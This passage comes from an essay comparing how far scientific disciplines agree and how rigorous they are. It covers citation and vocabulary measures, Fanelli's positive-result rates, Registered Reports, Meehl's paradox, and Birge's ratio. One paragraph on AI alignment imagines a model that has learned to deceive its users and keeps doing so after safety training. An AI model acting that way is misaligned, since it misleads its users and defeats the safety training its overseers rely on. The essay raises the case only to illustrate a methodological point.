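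The study is good evidence that the traits of papers change gradually from the physical to the social sciences. It is weaker evidence about agreement, because Fanelli and Glänzel tested the traits against the expected order of the disciplines and did not separately measure how far researchers in each one agreed. Traits such as longer papers and older references might follow the same order for other reasons. Fanelli and Glänzel acknowledge, for instance, that large teams may reflect large grants.

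### How shared references work

Fanelli and Glänzel considered shared references perhaps the most direct sign of agreement, since authors who cite the same literature have a common background. They compared papers published at almost the same time, so that few authors could have taken references from one another, and linked every pair of papers that had at least one reference in common.

Linking papers that share references gives two numbers for each paper, the number of other papers it is linked to and the average number of references it shares with each of them. A physics paper on a new superconductor might share six references with each of two other papers on the same material and none with any other paper, which gives it two links and an average of six shared references. A sociology paper might share a single reference, such as a classic by Émile Durkheim, with each of twenty papers on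 crime, religion and schools, which gives it twenty links and an average of one.

Fanelli and Glänzel found that papers in the physical sciences tended to share many references with few other papers, while papers in the social sciences tended to share few references with many others. This held even after they adjusted for the length of reference lists. They concluded that physical scientists gather around well-defined problems, while social scientists have more freedom in choosing what to build on.

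Researchers who share many references are reading the same papers, but they do not necessarily believe them. Two rival groups who argue for years about the same ten experiments will have many references in common. A narrow field may also score well because it has little else to cite, so this measure favours small young fields for much the same reason as Price's index does.

### The concentration of vocabulary

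Evans and colleagues analysed words instead of references because they wanted to measure both the agreement that Kuhn described and the rapid discovery that Collins emphasised. They used the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles, a 5% random sample of the work published in eight disciplines from 1991 to 2011, and divided them into seven three-year periods.

They expected researchers with a common paradigm to use a small set of words very often. Their consensus score is:

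Consensus = 1 − H / log V, where H = −Σ (p × log p)

Here p is a word's share of all the words in the sample, V is the number of different words, and Σ is the sum over all of them. H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the text is spread over its vocabulary. When every word is equally common, H reaches its maximum, log V, and the consensus score is 0. The score approaches 1 as a few words come to make up most of the text.

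Take a vocabulary of four words that make up 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the text. With natural logarithms:

H = (0.7 × 0.357) + 3 × (0.1 × 2.303) = 0.94

log V = log 4 = 1.39

Consensus = 1 − 0.94 / 1.39 = 0.32

The stability score shows whether the same words stay common from one period to the next. If f₁ and f₂ are the number of times a word appears in two consecutive periods:

Stability = Σ (f₁ × f₂) / (√Σf₁² × √Σf₂²)

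This is close to 1 when the common words keep roughly the same proportions. The score for rapid discovery ignores how often words appear and depends on how many drop out or come in. If S words appear in both periods, and the periods have V₁ and V₂ different words:

Rapid discovery = 1 − S / √(V₁ × V₂)

If each period has 100 different words and 60 appear in both, the score is 0.4. Evans and colleagues expected a mature field to score high on this measure too, because its researchers try out many new ideas and soon abandon most of them.

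On average, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. Physics ranked first for stability and political science last. Economics was more stable than biology and almost as stable as mathematics. The ranking for rapid discovery was less familiar, with chemistry and biology above physics, and sociology and political science above economics and psychology. Chemistry's lead may be partly due to the names of compounds, which often appear in one paper and never again.

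### Whether the size of the sample matters

The samples differ greatly in size because physicists and chemists publish much more. Across the seven periods, the physics sample totals over five million words and the sociology sample about a quarter of a million.

| Discipline | Words in the sample | Rank by words | Rank by stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 5.14 million | 1 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 4.05 million | 2 | 2 |
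| Biology | 1.06 million | 3 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 million | 4 | 3 |
| Economics | 0.68 million | 5 | 4 |
| Psychology | 0.51 million | 6 | 6 |
| Sociology | 0.26 million | 7 | 7 |
| Political science | 0.24 million | 8 | 8 |

Apart from biology, the disciplines are in the same order in both rankings. This could be a coincidence, but larger samples tend to get higher stability scores. In a small sample, chance has more effect on how often each word appears, so two periods will look less alike even if the discipline has not changed.

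The consensus score has a similar problem. A larger sample picks up more rare words, which raise log V much more than they raise H, so the score rises even though dividing by log V is meant to make vocabularies of different sizes comparable. Suppose a larger sample in the four-word example adds four more words, each making up 0.001 of the text, and the share of one of the original words falls from 0.1 to 0.096. The consensus score rises from 0.32 to 0.54, although the original four words still make up 99.6% of the text.

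Evans and colleagues repeated the analysis with broader definitions of each discipline and with phrases of up to five words, and got similar results. Scores based only on two-word phrases correlated at 0.94 or higher with the original scores. These checks deal with which articles belong to a discipline and with words that have several meanings, but Evans and colleagues do not report a test in which every discipline has the same number of words. Reducing each sample to the size of the political science sample would show how much of the ranking is due to sample size.

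The three scores also rise and fall together across the disciplines, which Evans and colleagues take as a sign that all three reflect how far a field has a paradigm. Sample size might explain part of the close link between consensus and stability. It is less likely to explain why rapid discovery rises with them, because small samples miss rare words by chance and so make a vocabulary appear to change faster. This effect may be why sociology and political science scored higher on rapid discovery than economics and psychology.

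### When a dispute closes

The scores for whole disciplines combine settled and unsettled questions. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman studied one question at a time, and they counted the harm from smoking as settled. For each question, they collected the papers, linked those that cited one another, and measured how sharply the network divided into groups.

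Shwed and Bearman took falling modularity as a sign that researchers were reaching agreement. Modularity is the share of citation links that fall inside groups minus the share that would do so by chance. If researchers are split into two equal camps and cite only their own side, all the links fall inside the camps, where chance would put half of them, so the modularity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If they cite both sides equally, it is 0.

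The test can make opponents look united if they constantly cite each other to disagree, and it can make researchers look divided if they work on separate parts of a problem. Shwed and Bearman did not think the method applied to whole disciplines, where some harmless argument is normal. Fanelli and Glänzel, who did compare whole disciplines, read modularity the opposite way. They found more of it in the physical sciences and took it as evidence that researchers were concentrating on clearly defined problems. Anyone who calculates the modularity of a young field must therefore decide beforehand whether its groups are rival camps or different specialties.

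*Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) applies the idea to new fields, using networks that link two older papers when later papers cite both. It finds that modularity falls as a research area emerges. Shwed and Bearman associated this pattern with the end of a dispute, but in a young field it may occur simply because researchers have begun to combine sources from several older fields.

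### Counting statements of disagreement

None of these networks distinguishes a citation that praises a paper from one that attacks it. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched for open disagreement in about four million articles that Elsevier published between 2000 and 2015. They looked for sentences that cited other work and contained words such as "contradict", "refute" or "controversy", in many cases near a word like "theory" or "results". They counted sentences whose authors disagreed with another paper and sentences that only reported that others did.

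Searches for words like "consensus" and "disagree" easily pick up irrelevant uses. A "consensus sequence" in genetics is a typical stretch of DNA, and "disagree" is often an answer on a questionnaire. Lamers and colleagues excluded these uses and had two people check each of over 3,000 sentences by hand.

Disagreement was most common in the social sciences and humanities and least common in mathematics and computer science, but it varied a good deal among the 817 smaller fields compared. The broad pattern fits the hierarchy, though the type of work in each field may explain some of it. A computer scientist can show that a new program is faster than an old one without contradicting anyone's findings. In medicine, two trials of the same drug can give opposite results, and authors are expected to mention the conflict. Frequent statements of disagreement may therefore show that researchers are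 checking one another's findings. The count also misses disagreement between groups of researchers who ignore each other's work.

Newer software classifies citations in more detail. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) describes a system that sorts statements about a paper by whether the citing authors adopt it, criticise it or use it as a benchmark. The three kinds were about equally common for Point Transformer, a neural network for three-dimensional data. A search for words like "refute" would probably have missed many of the criticisms and most of the evidence that people were using the work.

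Language models can also summarise what a whole literature claims. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) tested this on high-temperature superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in certain materials at unusually high temperatures, which physicists have not fully explained. The model found patterns of agreement that differed between families of materials and changed over time. The overall distribution of opinions stayed much the same when the researchers reworded their instructions or switched to another model, but the balance between the proposed explanations shifted when they gave more weight to influential papers. The method seems to read papers consistently, but researchers still have to decide whether much-cited papers should count for more.

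### Whether the measures record custom

The main objection to all these measures is that they may reflect a discipline's customs rather than how much its members agree. Sociologists may write long papers, cite books and work alone because their teachers did, whether or not they disagree with one another. Even real agreement may come from social pressure rather than evidence.

Fanelli and Glänzel accept that custom has a strong influence but argue that a field's subject matter limits which customs it can adopt. They point out that no individual author controls the pattern of shared references across thousands of papers. They also argue that researchers in many disciplines envy physics and could have copied its customs if customs were arbitrary, in which case most papers would look like astrophysics by now. The use of "I" and "we", the trait that most obviously depends on style, best fitted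 a simple split between the natural and social sciences, whereas most other traits changed gradually across disciplines.

The point about individual control is not very convincing, because customs are collective too. Nobody controls how a language changes, yet its grammar is a matter of convention. The point about envy is better, since imitation should have made the differences smaller. But some customs are expensive to copy, and a sociologist who admires particle physics cannot easily fund a team of a thousand.

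Evidence on where researchers want to publish also suggests that a field's customs affect measures of consensus. Fanelli and Glänzel expected researchers who agree about which problems are important to concentrate on a few leading journals. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) asked academics which journals and other outlets they would consider. On average, economists shared 44% of their choices with others in their field, compared with 35% for chemists, 32% for physicists, 11% for engineers and 8% for computer scientists. Economists study something far more complex than physicists do, so the complexity of the subject cannot explain this order. On this measure, a young field that grows up within computer science may look divided partly because computer scientists publish in so many places.

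Economics is a difficult case for both sides. Economists study human behaviour, but their language was nearly as stable as that of mathematicians. Evans and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because economists use mathematical models and try to set themselves apart from other social scientists. Fanelli and Glänzel allow for social sciences with high levels of agreement, so economics does not refute them. But the same models would have given economists a common vocabulary even if they disagreed about what causes unemployment, so counting their words cannot show whether they agreed.

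## Rates of positive results by discipline

Daniele Fanelli compared the sciences by how often they report positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis being tested. He chose this measure because it depends on how research turns out as well as how people write it up, whereas economists, for example, may share a vocabulary by custom. He expected the softer sciences to report more positive results because their researchers have more freedom to find what they hope to find.

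### Fanelli's count of 2,434 papers

For *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli searched 10,837 journals for papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a close variant. He took a random sample from any discipline with more than 150 such papers. He then read each paper's abstract or full text and counted the result as positive if the authors reported full or partial support for the first hypothesis they mentioned. The final sample contained 2,434 papers in 20 disciplines. No mathematics paper qualified.

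Of these papers, 2,045 (84%) reported a positive result. The rate ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Fanelli compared disciplines by their odds, the number of positive papers for each negative one. The odds were about 2.4 in space science and about 10.8 in psychology and psychiatry, an odds ratio of about 4.6.

Some of the difference could come from the kinds of papers each discipline publishes. Papers that tested several hypotheses more often reported that the first one had failed, perhaps because authors like to reject one idea before presenting a better one. These papers were much more common in the social sciences. Fanelli adjusted for this, and in the broader comparisons he also adjusted for whether a discipline was pure or applied.

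| Comparison | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and physical sciences | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Social and physical sciences | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| Behavioural research on people and physical or chemical research on non-living material | 3.4 | 2.2 to 5.1 |
| Psychology and psychiatry, and space science | 4.9 | 2.4 to 10.2 |
| Economics and business, and space science | 5.1 | 2.4 to 10.8 |

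The difference looks smaller in percentages than as an odds ratio of 2.3. For papers in pure disciplines that tested a single hypothesis, Fanelli's model implies positive-result rates of about 79% in the physical sciences and 89% in the social sciences.

### Why more confirmation might mean less rigour

Fanelli argued that a higher rate of positive results suggests a less advanced science, although one might expect advanced sciences to confirm more hypotheses because their theories predict better. He reasoned that a paper's chance of reporting a positive result depends on whether the hypothesis is true, how strictly the researchers test it, and the statistical power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Power is usually low in the social sciences, where samples are small and measurements noisy. If nothing else differed, social scientists would miss more real effects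 than physicists and report fewer positive results. Since they report more, either their hypotheses are true more often or their tests are easier to pass.

Fanelli thought it unlikely that social scientists had better theories than physicists, or that they chose safer hypotheses, since every field rewards originality. He thought the flexibility of their methods was a more likely explanation. A psychologist who wants to know whether violent films make people aggressive can measure aggression with a questionnaire, a staged argument or how long one volunteer subjects another to an unpleasant noise. If one measure shows no effect, another may. An astronomer who predicts the brightness of a star has fewer alternatives to try if the first result doesn't support the prediction.

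A comparison within the study best supports this reading. The odds of a positive result were about twice as high in behavioural research on people as in behavioural research on animals. Fanelli pointed out that people can sense what an experimenter expects and may act accordingly. In non-behavioural biological research, he found no significant difference between human and non-human subjects.

But a field might also have a high rate because it is young. Fanelli mentions a theory that new fields begin by testing whether two observable things are related, and later test hypotheses about the hidden mechanisms behind the relationship. Ecologists might first ask whether birds lay fewer eggs in cold springs, and later whether a particular hormone is responsible. The later hypothesis is more specific and so less likely to be true. On this account, the rate of positive results falls as a field develops,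 even if its researchers are honest and careful from the start.

### Where the pattern fails

The order appeared only in the pure disciplines. Rates were high in all the applied disciplines, such as engineering and clinical medicine, and the odds ratio between the applied social and physical sciences was only 1.1. Materials science had higher adjusted odds of a positive result than any biological discipline. An engineer may test a new alloy only after months of informal trials, when a positive result is already likely. A field whose members mostly build and improve things may therefore have a high rate whether or not it is mature.

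Physics and chemistry also had higher rates of positive results than general social science, which includes sociology. Fanelli listed this among the exceptions to the hierarchy, but it disappears in his adjusted figures, where the odds ratios relative to space science are 2.4 for physics, 2.5 for chemistry and 2.7 for general social science. These ratios are too close to rank the three disciplines. With about 120 papers in an average discipline, each rate has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

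A paper's discipline also did little to predict its result. Fanelli's statistical models explained at most 5.1% of the variation between papers. He replied that studies in ecology typically explain no more, and that broad categories such as "social science" hide differences between specialties. Average rates can still differ between disciplines, but most of what determines a paper's result is unrelated to its place in the hierarchy.

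Fanelli classified the papers himself and knew which discipline each came from, so his expectations could have influenced him. An untrained assistant agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers, which suggests that the judgments were fairly easy, but this is a very small check. Fanelli also could not rule out that researchers in different fields use the phrase "test the hypothesis" on different occasions. If astronomers tend to write it when a prediction fails and sociologists when one succeeds, searching for the phrase would have produced some of the pattern. His sample also omits most social science, which is descriptive or appears in books.

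### The rate to expect without bias

It is hard to say whether 84% or 91.5% is too high without knowing what rate to expect. Fanelli's three components give an answer. If t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and α is the false-positive rate, meaning the chance that a false hypothesis passes the test, then the expected positive-result rate is:

P = (t × power) + ((1 − t) × α)

Suppose that half of a field's hypotheses are true, that its tests have a power of 0.8, and that α is 0.05, the usual standard:

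P = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.425

So researchers who ran 1,000 studies and published them all would report 425 positive results and 575 negative ones. Now suppose they publish every positive result but only 18 of the negative ones, or about 3%. Readers will see 443 papers, of which 96% are positive. In general, if researchers publish a share f of their negative results, the published rate is:

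Published rate = P / (P + f × (1 − P))

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Replication Index's *Estimating Power, Publication Bias, and the False Discovery Risk of Psychological Science* (2025) uses the same formula with much more pessimistic figures. It assumes that only about 9% of psychologists' hypotheses are true, an estimate taken from a betting market on the results of replication experiments.

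| Share of hypotheses true | Power | Expected positive rate | Share of negative results published if the published rate is 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 86% | 26% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 72.5% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 42.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 9.5% | 0.4% |

The top row describes a field with excellent theories and precise measurements, which would honestly report 86% positive results. Fanelli found about the same rate for 2007 across all the sciences combined. A high rate is therefore suspicious only if there is reason to think the field's hypotheses are risky or its tests are weak.

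In psychology, the rate of positive results sometimes seems too high for the statistical power of the studies. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (2021) reviewed studies of whether people find a statement more believable when they have heard it before. Of the 129 studies that reported a statistical test of the overall effect, 124 (96%) found it. Even if the effect is real in every case, a rate that high would require an average power of 96%. Estimates of average power in psychology as a whole are below 50% and perhaps as low as 35%. Some of the studies reviewed had as few as 12 participants.

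Researchers can also reach 96% without hiding negative results, by trying several analyses and reporting one that gives a positive result, which raises α. In the example above, the rate would be only 90% even if every false hypothesis passed, so some true hypotheses that had failed by chance would also have to pass on reanalysis. Some of these positive results would be correct, but the published rate would not indicate how good the theories were.

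### Registered Reports

Registered Reports, a newer kind of article, show roughly what psychologists find when they cannot hide the outcome. Researchers send a journal their hypotheses and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and if the journal accepts it, the editors promise to publish the results whatever they are.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Like Fanelli, they checked whether each paper reported support for its first hypothesis, and found that 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports did. In a separate count, cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024), Allen and Mehler found null results in 60% of Registered Reports, five times the share in regular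 articles.

The 44% is close to the 42.5% in the worked example, but this does not confirm the example's assumptions. Many other combinations of statistical power and the share of hypotheses that are true would also give a rate of about 44%, including a power of 0.95 with 44% of hypotheses true.

The two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. *Positive result rates in psychology* (2019), an earlier version of the comparison that Scheel presented at a conference, found that 42 of 68 Registered Reports were replications, while none of the ordinary papers were. Psychologists often replicate a study because they doubt it, so one would expect replications to fail more often. Among the Registered Reports, 36% of the replications and 54% of the original studies had positive results. Even 54% is far below the 96% for ordinary papers, so the replications explain only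 a small part of the gap. Researchers may also prefer Registered Reports when they expect a negative result, because an ordinary journal might reject it.

Selective publication alone may not explain the rest of the gap. According to the 2024 article on mental health research, researchers published 98% of the positive results and 48% of the negative results from antidepressant trials. If psychologists published at those rates and 42.5% of all their results were positive, about 60% of their published results would be positive. To reach 96%, they would have to suppress far more of their negative results than the drug researchers did, or turn many of them into positive ones by choosing a convenient analysis. Scheel and colleagues consider both explanations plausible and do not separate their effects.

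### Meehl's paradox

The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that even when psychologists publish every result and never adjust an analysis, their tests may be too easy to pass. He observed that better measurement makes a theory harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology.

A physical theory usually predicts a number, such as the angle by which the Sun's gravity bends a ray of light. A rough measurement might fit many theories, but a precise one will rule out any theory whose number is slightly wrong. A psychological theory usually predicts only a direction, for example that girls will score higher than boys on some test. The researcher then tries to reject the null hypothesis that girls do no better than boys. Meehl thought that two groups almost never have exactly the same average on anything, because so many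 influences affect the result. A large enough study will find the difference, and a theory with no merit has an even chance of having predicted its direction correctly.

Meehl and his colleague David Lykken compared 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religion, choice of college and interest in woodworking, using data from more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs. With a sample this large, a psychologist who invented a theory linking woodworking to birth order would very probably find a relationship, and would be right about its direction half the time.

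Suppose the true averages of two groups differ by one-twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary. One theory predicts only the direction of the difference, chosen at random. Another predicts its exact size but is wrong by one-twentieth of a standard deviation. Their chances of passing ordinary tests at the 0.05 level change with sample size as follows.

| People in each group | Theory that guesses a direction | Theory that predicts a slightly wrong number |
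|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 6% |

In large studies of this kind, the chance that a worthless theory will pass is therefore closer to 0.5 than to the 0.05 in the formula. Meehl compared such a success to correctly forecasting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days that month. If half of a field's theories are true and its tests have almost perfect power, about 75% of its results will be positive, even if nobody hides anything.

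The argument applies best to studies that compare existing groups. Meehl admitted that it was less convincing for experiments that randomly assign people to conditions, because many treatments might have almost no effect. He thought it still held, since nearly anything an experimenter does will slightly change people's attention or mood. Psychology experiments have rarely had thousands of participants. In small samples a meritless theory passes only slightly more than 5% of the time, so Meehl's paradox explains little of the 96% rate in ordinary papers.

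The statistician Andrew Gelman returned to the argument in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (January 2026), using the planets to show how failed tests help physicists. Astronomers rejected Copernicus's circular orbits in favour of Kepler's ellipses. More data showed that the ellipses were not quite right either, which eventually led to the discovery of new planets and to general relativity. A psychologist who rejects the hypothesis of no difference learns much less, because hardly anyone believed it in the first place. But Gelman would rather psychologists kept improving approximate models than imitated physicists' exact ones, because too much is going on in a person's head.

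One reader of Gelman's article objected that the contrast with physics is too sharp. Physicists also estimate some of the quantities in their theories, so they too predict a range of values, though a narrow one. Predicting only the direction of an effect can also be a demanding test when the opposite result is a serious possibility. If most doctors expect a longer course of treatment to help, a theory that correctly predicts harm has passed a hard test without predicting any number. The important question for any field is how many plausible outcomes its hypotheses exclude, and its rate of positive results gives no information about that.

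### Whether negative results are disappearing

Fanelli later extended his sample to more than 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007. In *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012), he reported that the rate of positive results had grown by over 22%, from 70% to 86%. The increase was strongest in the social sciences and some biomedical fields. Fanelli concluded that research was becoming less pioneering, less objective or both. The yearly rate peaked at 88.6% in 2005, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026).

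Growing competition for jobs and grants, which Fanelli was investigating, is a more likely cause of the rise in positive results than immaturity, and it could raise the rate in any field, old or new. If a high rate were a sign of immaturity, most of the sciences would have become less mature in seventeen years.

De Winter and Dodou (2015), two engineers at Delft University of Technology, challenged both of Fanelli's claims in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*. They searched the abstracts of about 30 million papers from 1990 to 2013 for p-values and common phrases. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, and they compared p-values just below and just above this threshold.

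| Positive and negative expressions | Positive for each negative, 1990 | Positive for each negative, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| p-values of 0.041–0.049 and 0.051–0.059 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| "Significant difference" and "no significant difference" | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| "p < 0.05" and "p > 0.05" | 19.7 | 5.6 |

Positive results became relatively more common by two of these measures and much less common by the third. Their estimates of how common positive results were in 1990 also differ by a factor of more than thirty. Some of the phrases are poor guides to whether a hypothesis succeeded. A doctor who writes that there was "no significant difference" between a cheap drug and an expensive one may have confirmed her prediction.

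De Winter and Dodou stressed that negative results were not disappearing, since the share of abstracts with p-values just above the significance threshold had more than tripled. In *Response to de Winter and Dodou (2014)*, a reply to an early draft, Fanelli said he had never claimed that the number of negative results was falling, only their share of all tests, and he thought the draft supported that claim. He was right about what his own paper claimed, though its title is easy to misread.

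De Winter and Dodou suspected that the trend in p-values near 0.05 arose because researchers were increasingly adjusting their analyses to get results below that threshold. Lakens (2015), in *On the challenges of drawing conclusions from p-values just below 0.05*, thought a fall in average power explained the trend better. He suggested that growing publication bias had made results just above the threshold relatively rarer. His explanation is consistent with Fanelli's view that the literature was becoming more selective, but it doesn't assume that more researchers were manipulating their analyses.

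De Winter and Dodou took the data from the graphs in Fanelli's 2012 paper and found average positive-result rates of 78.3% in the physical sciences, 80.1% in the biological sciences and 81.5% in the social sciences. The order fits the hierarchy of the sciences, as Fanelli predicted, but the odds ratio between the social and physical sciences is only about 1.2. Fanelli objected that they had hidden the difference by combining pure and applied disciplines, and pointed out that de Winter and Dodou's database puts some papers in more than one discipline. In the published version, de Winter and Dodou repeated their own searches using only papers that belonged to a single discipline and got similar results.

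They also argued that the rate of positive results had not clearly risen faster in the social sciences than in the physical sciences, because the confidence intervals for the two trends overlapped. This test is too strict, since the intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the trends is statistically significant. The rate rose by 1.44 percentage points a year in the social sciences and 0.65 in the physical sciences. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence that the trends differed.

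If so, the hierarchy of positive results may be fairly recent. De Winter and Dodou's figures imply that the social sciences had a slightly lower rate than the physical sciences in the early 1990s and overtook them later in the decade. People and societies did not become more complex over that time, so complexity cannot explain the change. The traits of papers that Fanelli and Glänzel measured gave the hierarchy firmer support, although they are a weaker guide to how research turns out.

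Psychology's rate of positive results has not come down. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* (2018) notes that studies over five decades have put it above 90%. Scheel and colleagues' 96% comes from papers published between 2013 and 2018, when psychologists were already worried about how often repeated experiments failed. Because the rate has stayed so high for half a century while theories and methods changed, it probably reflects psychologists' publishing practices more than their knowledge.

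### Machine learning and AI alignment

Machine-learning papers seldom say they are testing a hypothesis, but many do so implicitly. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results, describes the usual null hypothesis as the claim that a new method does not predict significantly better than existing ones. A positive result therefore means that the new method did significantly better. *Position* also says that the field publishes almost only positive results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) had already described a "chronic allergy" to negative results and proposed that reviewers judge papers without seeing the results, much as they do for Registered Reports.

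The best count covers one specialty, the use of machine learning to solve the equations that describe moving fluids. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that compared a machine-learning method with a standard numerical one. Researchers claimed that their machine-learning method was better in 76 of these articles (93%) and said it was worse in only four. McGreivy and Hakim also examined 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, of which 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results.

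A 93% success rate may not mean that machine learning is very good at this task, because many of the comparisons were unfair. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* recounts that 79% of the claims of superiority relied on weak baselines, in which a method is compared with a poor version of its competitor. Beating a weak baseline is like correctly guessing a direction in Meehl's example, since a method with little merit can do it. The researchers could have published every result they obtained and still given a misleading picture of the field.

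Fanelli's 2010 sample included computer science, which had one of the lower rates, about 83% for papers with a single hypothesis. McGreivy and Hakim's figure of 93% is not evidence that computer scientists have since become less rigorous, because Fanelli counted papers that announced a hypothesis, while McGreivy and Hakim counted papers that introduced or compared methods. People who invent a method usually improve it until it outperforms the alternatives.

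There appears to be no published count for machine learning as a whole or for AI alignment. Fanelli's method would transfer badly to alignment, because a positive result there can be bad news. For example, researchers might predict that a model that has learned to deceive its users will still do so after safety training. If they are right, their paper counts as positive even though the training failed. If the training's designers ran the same experiment and expected the training to work, their paper would count as negative. Calculating a rate for alignment would require a record of what each team predicted before its experiment, and few teams publish their predictions in advance.

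## Agreement between repeated experiments

A positive result is worth more if other researchers can repeat the experiment and get a similar answer. Hedges (1987), in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, tested whether physicists manage this far more often than psychologists do, as most people assume. He applied one statistic to 13 reviews of measurements in particle physics and 13 reviews of studies in psychology and education, and found almost the same amount of disagreement in both sets.

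### Birge's ratio

Repeated measurements rarely match exactly, because each has some random error, which researchers report as a standard error. In 1932 the physicist Raymond Birge proposed a way to check whether results differ by more than their standard errors predict. Suppose k experiments give the results T₁ to Tₖ, with standard errors S₁ to Sₖ. Birge first took an average, T̄, in which each result has a weight of 1/S², so that precise experiments count for more. His ratio is then:

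R = Σ[(Tᵢ − T̄)² / Sᵢ²] / (k − 1)

The ratio should be about 1 if the results differ only through random error. A much larger value suggests that some researchers underestimated their errors or that the experiments did not measure quite the same thing.

Take three results of 10, 11 and 12, each with a standard error of 0.5. Their average is 11, so:

R = (1/0.25 + 0/0.25 + 1/0.25) / (3 − 1) = 8/2 = 4

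Random error alone would produce a ratio this high less than 2% of the time. If each standard error were 1, the ratio would be 1, and the same three results would agree as well as expected. The ratio therefore depends on both how close the results are and how accurately researchers estimate their errors.

Physicists now usually take the square root. In this example it is 2, so doubling every standard error would make the results consistent. According to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024), the groups that compile physical constants and particle properties rely on this correction. They can also drop the results that fit worst. *Pseudoscalar meson dominance, the pion-nucleon coupling constant and the Goldberger-Treiman discrepancy* (2025) shows both options for ten conflicting measurements of a short-lived particle. Physicists can discard two as outliers,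 or keep all ten and multiply the errors by 1.6.

### Physics and psychology compared

The physics reviews came from the Particle Data Group, an international team that compiles the known properties of particles. Hedges used its reviews of the masses and lifetimes of relatively stable particles when physicists had completed at least ten studies. The psychology reviews covered subjects such as sex differences in spatial ability, open classrooms, school desegregation and the effect of teachers' expectations on pupils' IQ.

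| | Physics | Psychology and education |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of studies in a review | 13.9 | 32.1 |
| Average ratio with all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Share of studies left out | 34% | 4.3% |
| Average ratio without them | 1.43 | 1.32 |

The median ratios are also close, at 1.62 and 1.61 when all studies are included, so a few extreme reviews do not explain the similarity. Six of the 13 physics reviews contained statistically significant disagreement. Hedges also reports six for psychology, although his table shows seven.

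Thirteen reviews are too few to establish that the fields are equal. The ratios vary so much between reviews that the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 1. Hedges also did not choose the reviews at random, and he said he picked psychology reviews partly for their rigorous methods. He offered the comparison only as an illustration.

The way reviewers calculated some of the ratios also favored psychology. The reviewers of spatial ability expected sex differences to emerge in adolescence, so they let the effect differ between age groups and didn't count differences between those groups as disagreement. Physicists who measure the mass of a pion can't let it differ between groups of experiments. Grouping studies is reasonable if theory suggests the groups in advance, but a reviewer who chooses them after seeing the results can make almost any set of studies look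 consistent.

### The studies physicists left out

The Particle Data Group left out about 40% of the available studies on average. It excluded results that were preliminary, lacked a stated error, came from poor data or relied on assumptions it did not accept. It also excluded results that conflicted with the others, so the remaining results were bound to agree more closely. Comparing the group's selected studies (1.43) with every study in the psychology reviews (2.09) would lead to the wrong conclusion that physicists' experiments agreed much better.

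Hedges removed psychology studies one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced disagreement most. The physicists excluded many of their studies for other reasons, and in four of the 13 reviews the ratio went up afterwards. For the lifetime of the neutral pion, they kept six of 11 studies and the ratio rose from 3.79 to 4.04. So the table also doesn't show that physicists had to discard eight times as many studies to get the same agreement.

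The fairest comparison is between the ratios for all studies, but even that may overstate how well results in psychology agree. Psychologists leave many negative results unpublished, so reviewers may never see the studies whose results differ most from the rest.

### Why equal ratios do not mean equal success

Suppose three physicists measure a length as 10.000, 10.001 and 10.002 centimetres, each with a standard error of 0.0005. Birge's ratio is 4, as in the earlier example, but these results differ by at most 0.02%, whereas the earlier results of 10, 11 and 12 were spread over 18% of their average. The physicists have underestimated their errors just as badly, but they know the length well enough for almost any purpose.

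Hedges anticipated this objection and argued that relative accuracy is hard to define for most psychological tests because their scales have no true zero. A psychologist can add 100 points to every score and make the percentage error much smaller without improving the measurement. He also gave examples of inaccurate measurements in physics. One laboratory measured how well the same sample of the metal gadolinium conducted heat in 1967 and again in 1969. The laboratory estimated that the two sets of measurements were accurate to within 1% and 0.5%, but they differed by up to 500%. Still, he conceded that physicists' measurements nearly always have much better relative accuracy when both fields measure something with a true zero, such as time.

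A much larger study, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), supports both Hedges's finding and the objection to it. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by the pair's combined standard error.

| Type of measurement | Pairs that differ by more than 2 combined errors | Pairs that differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
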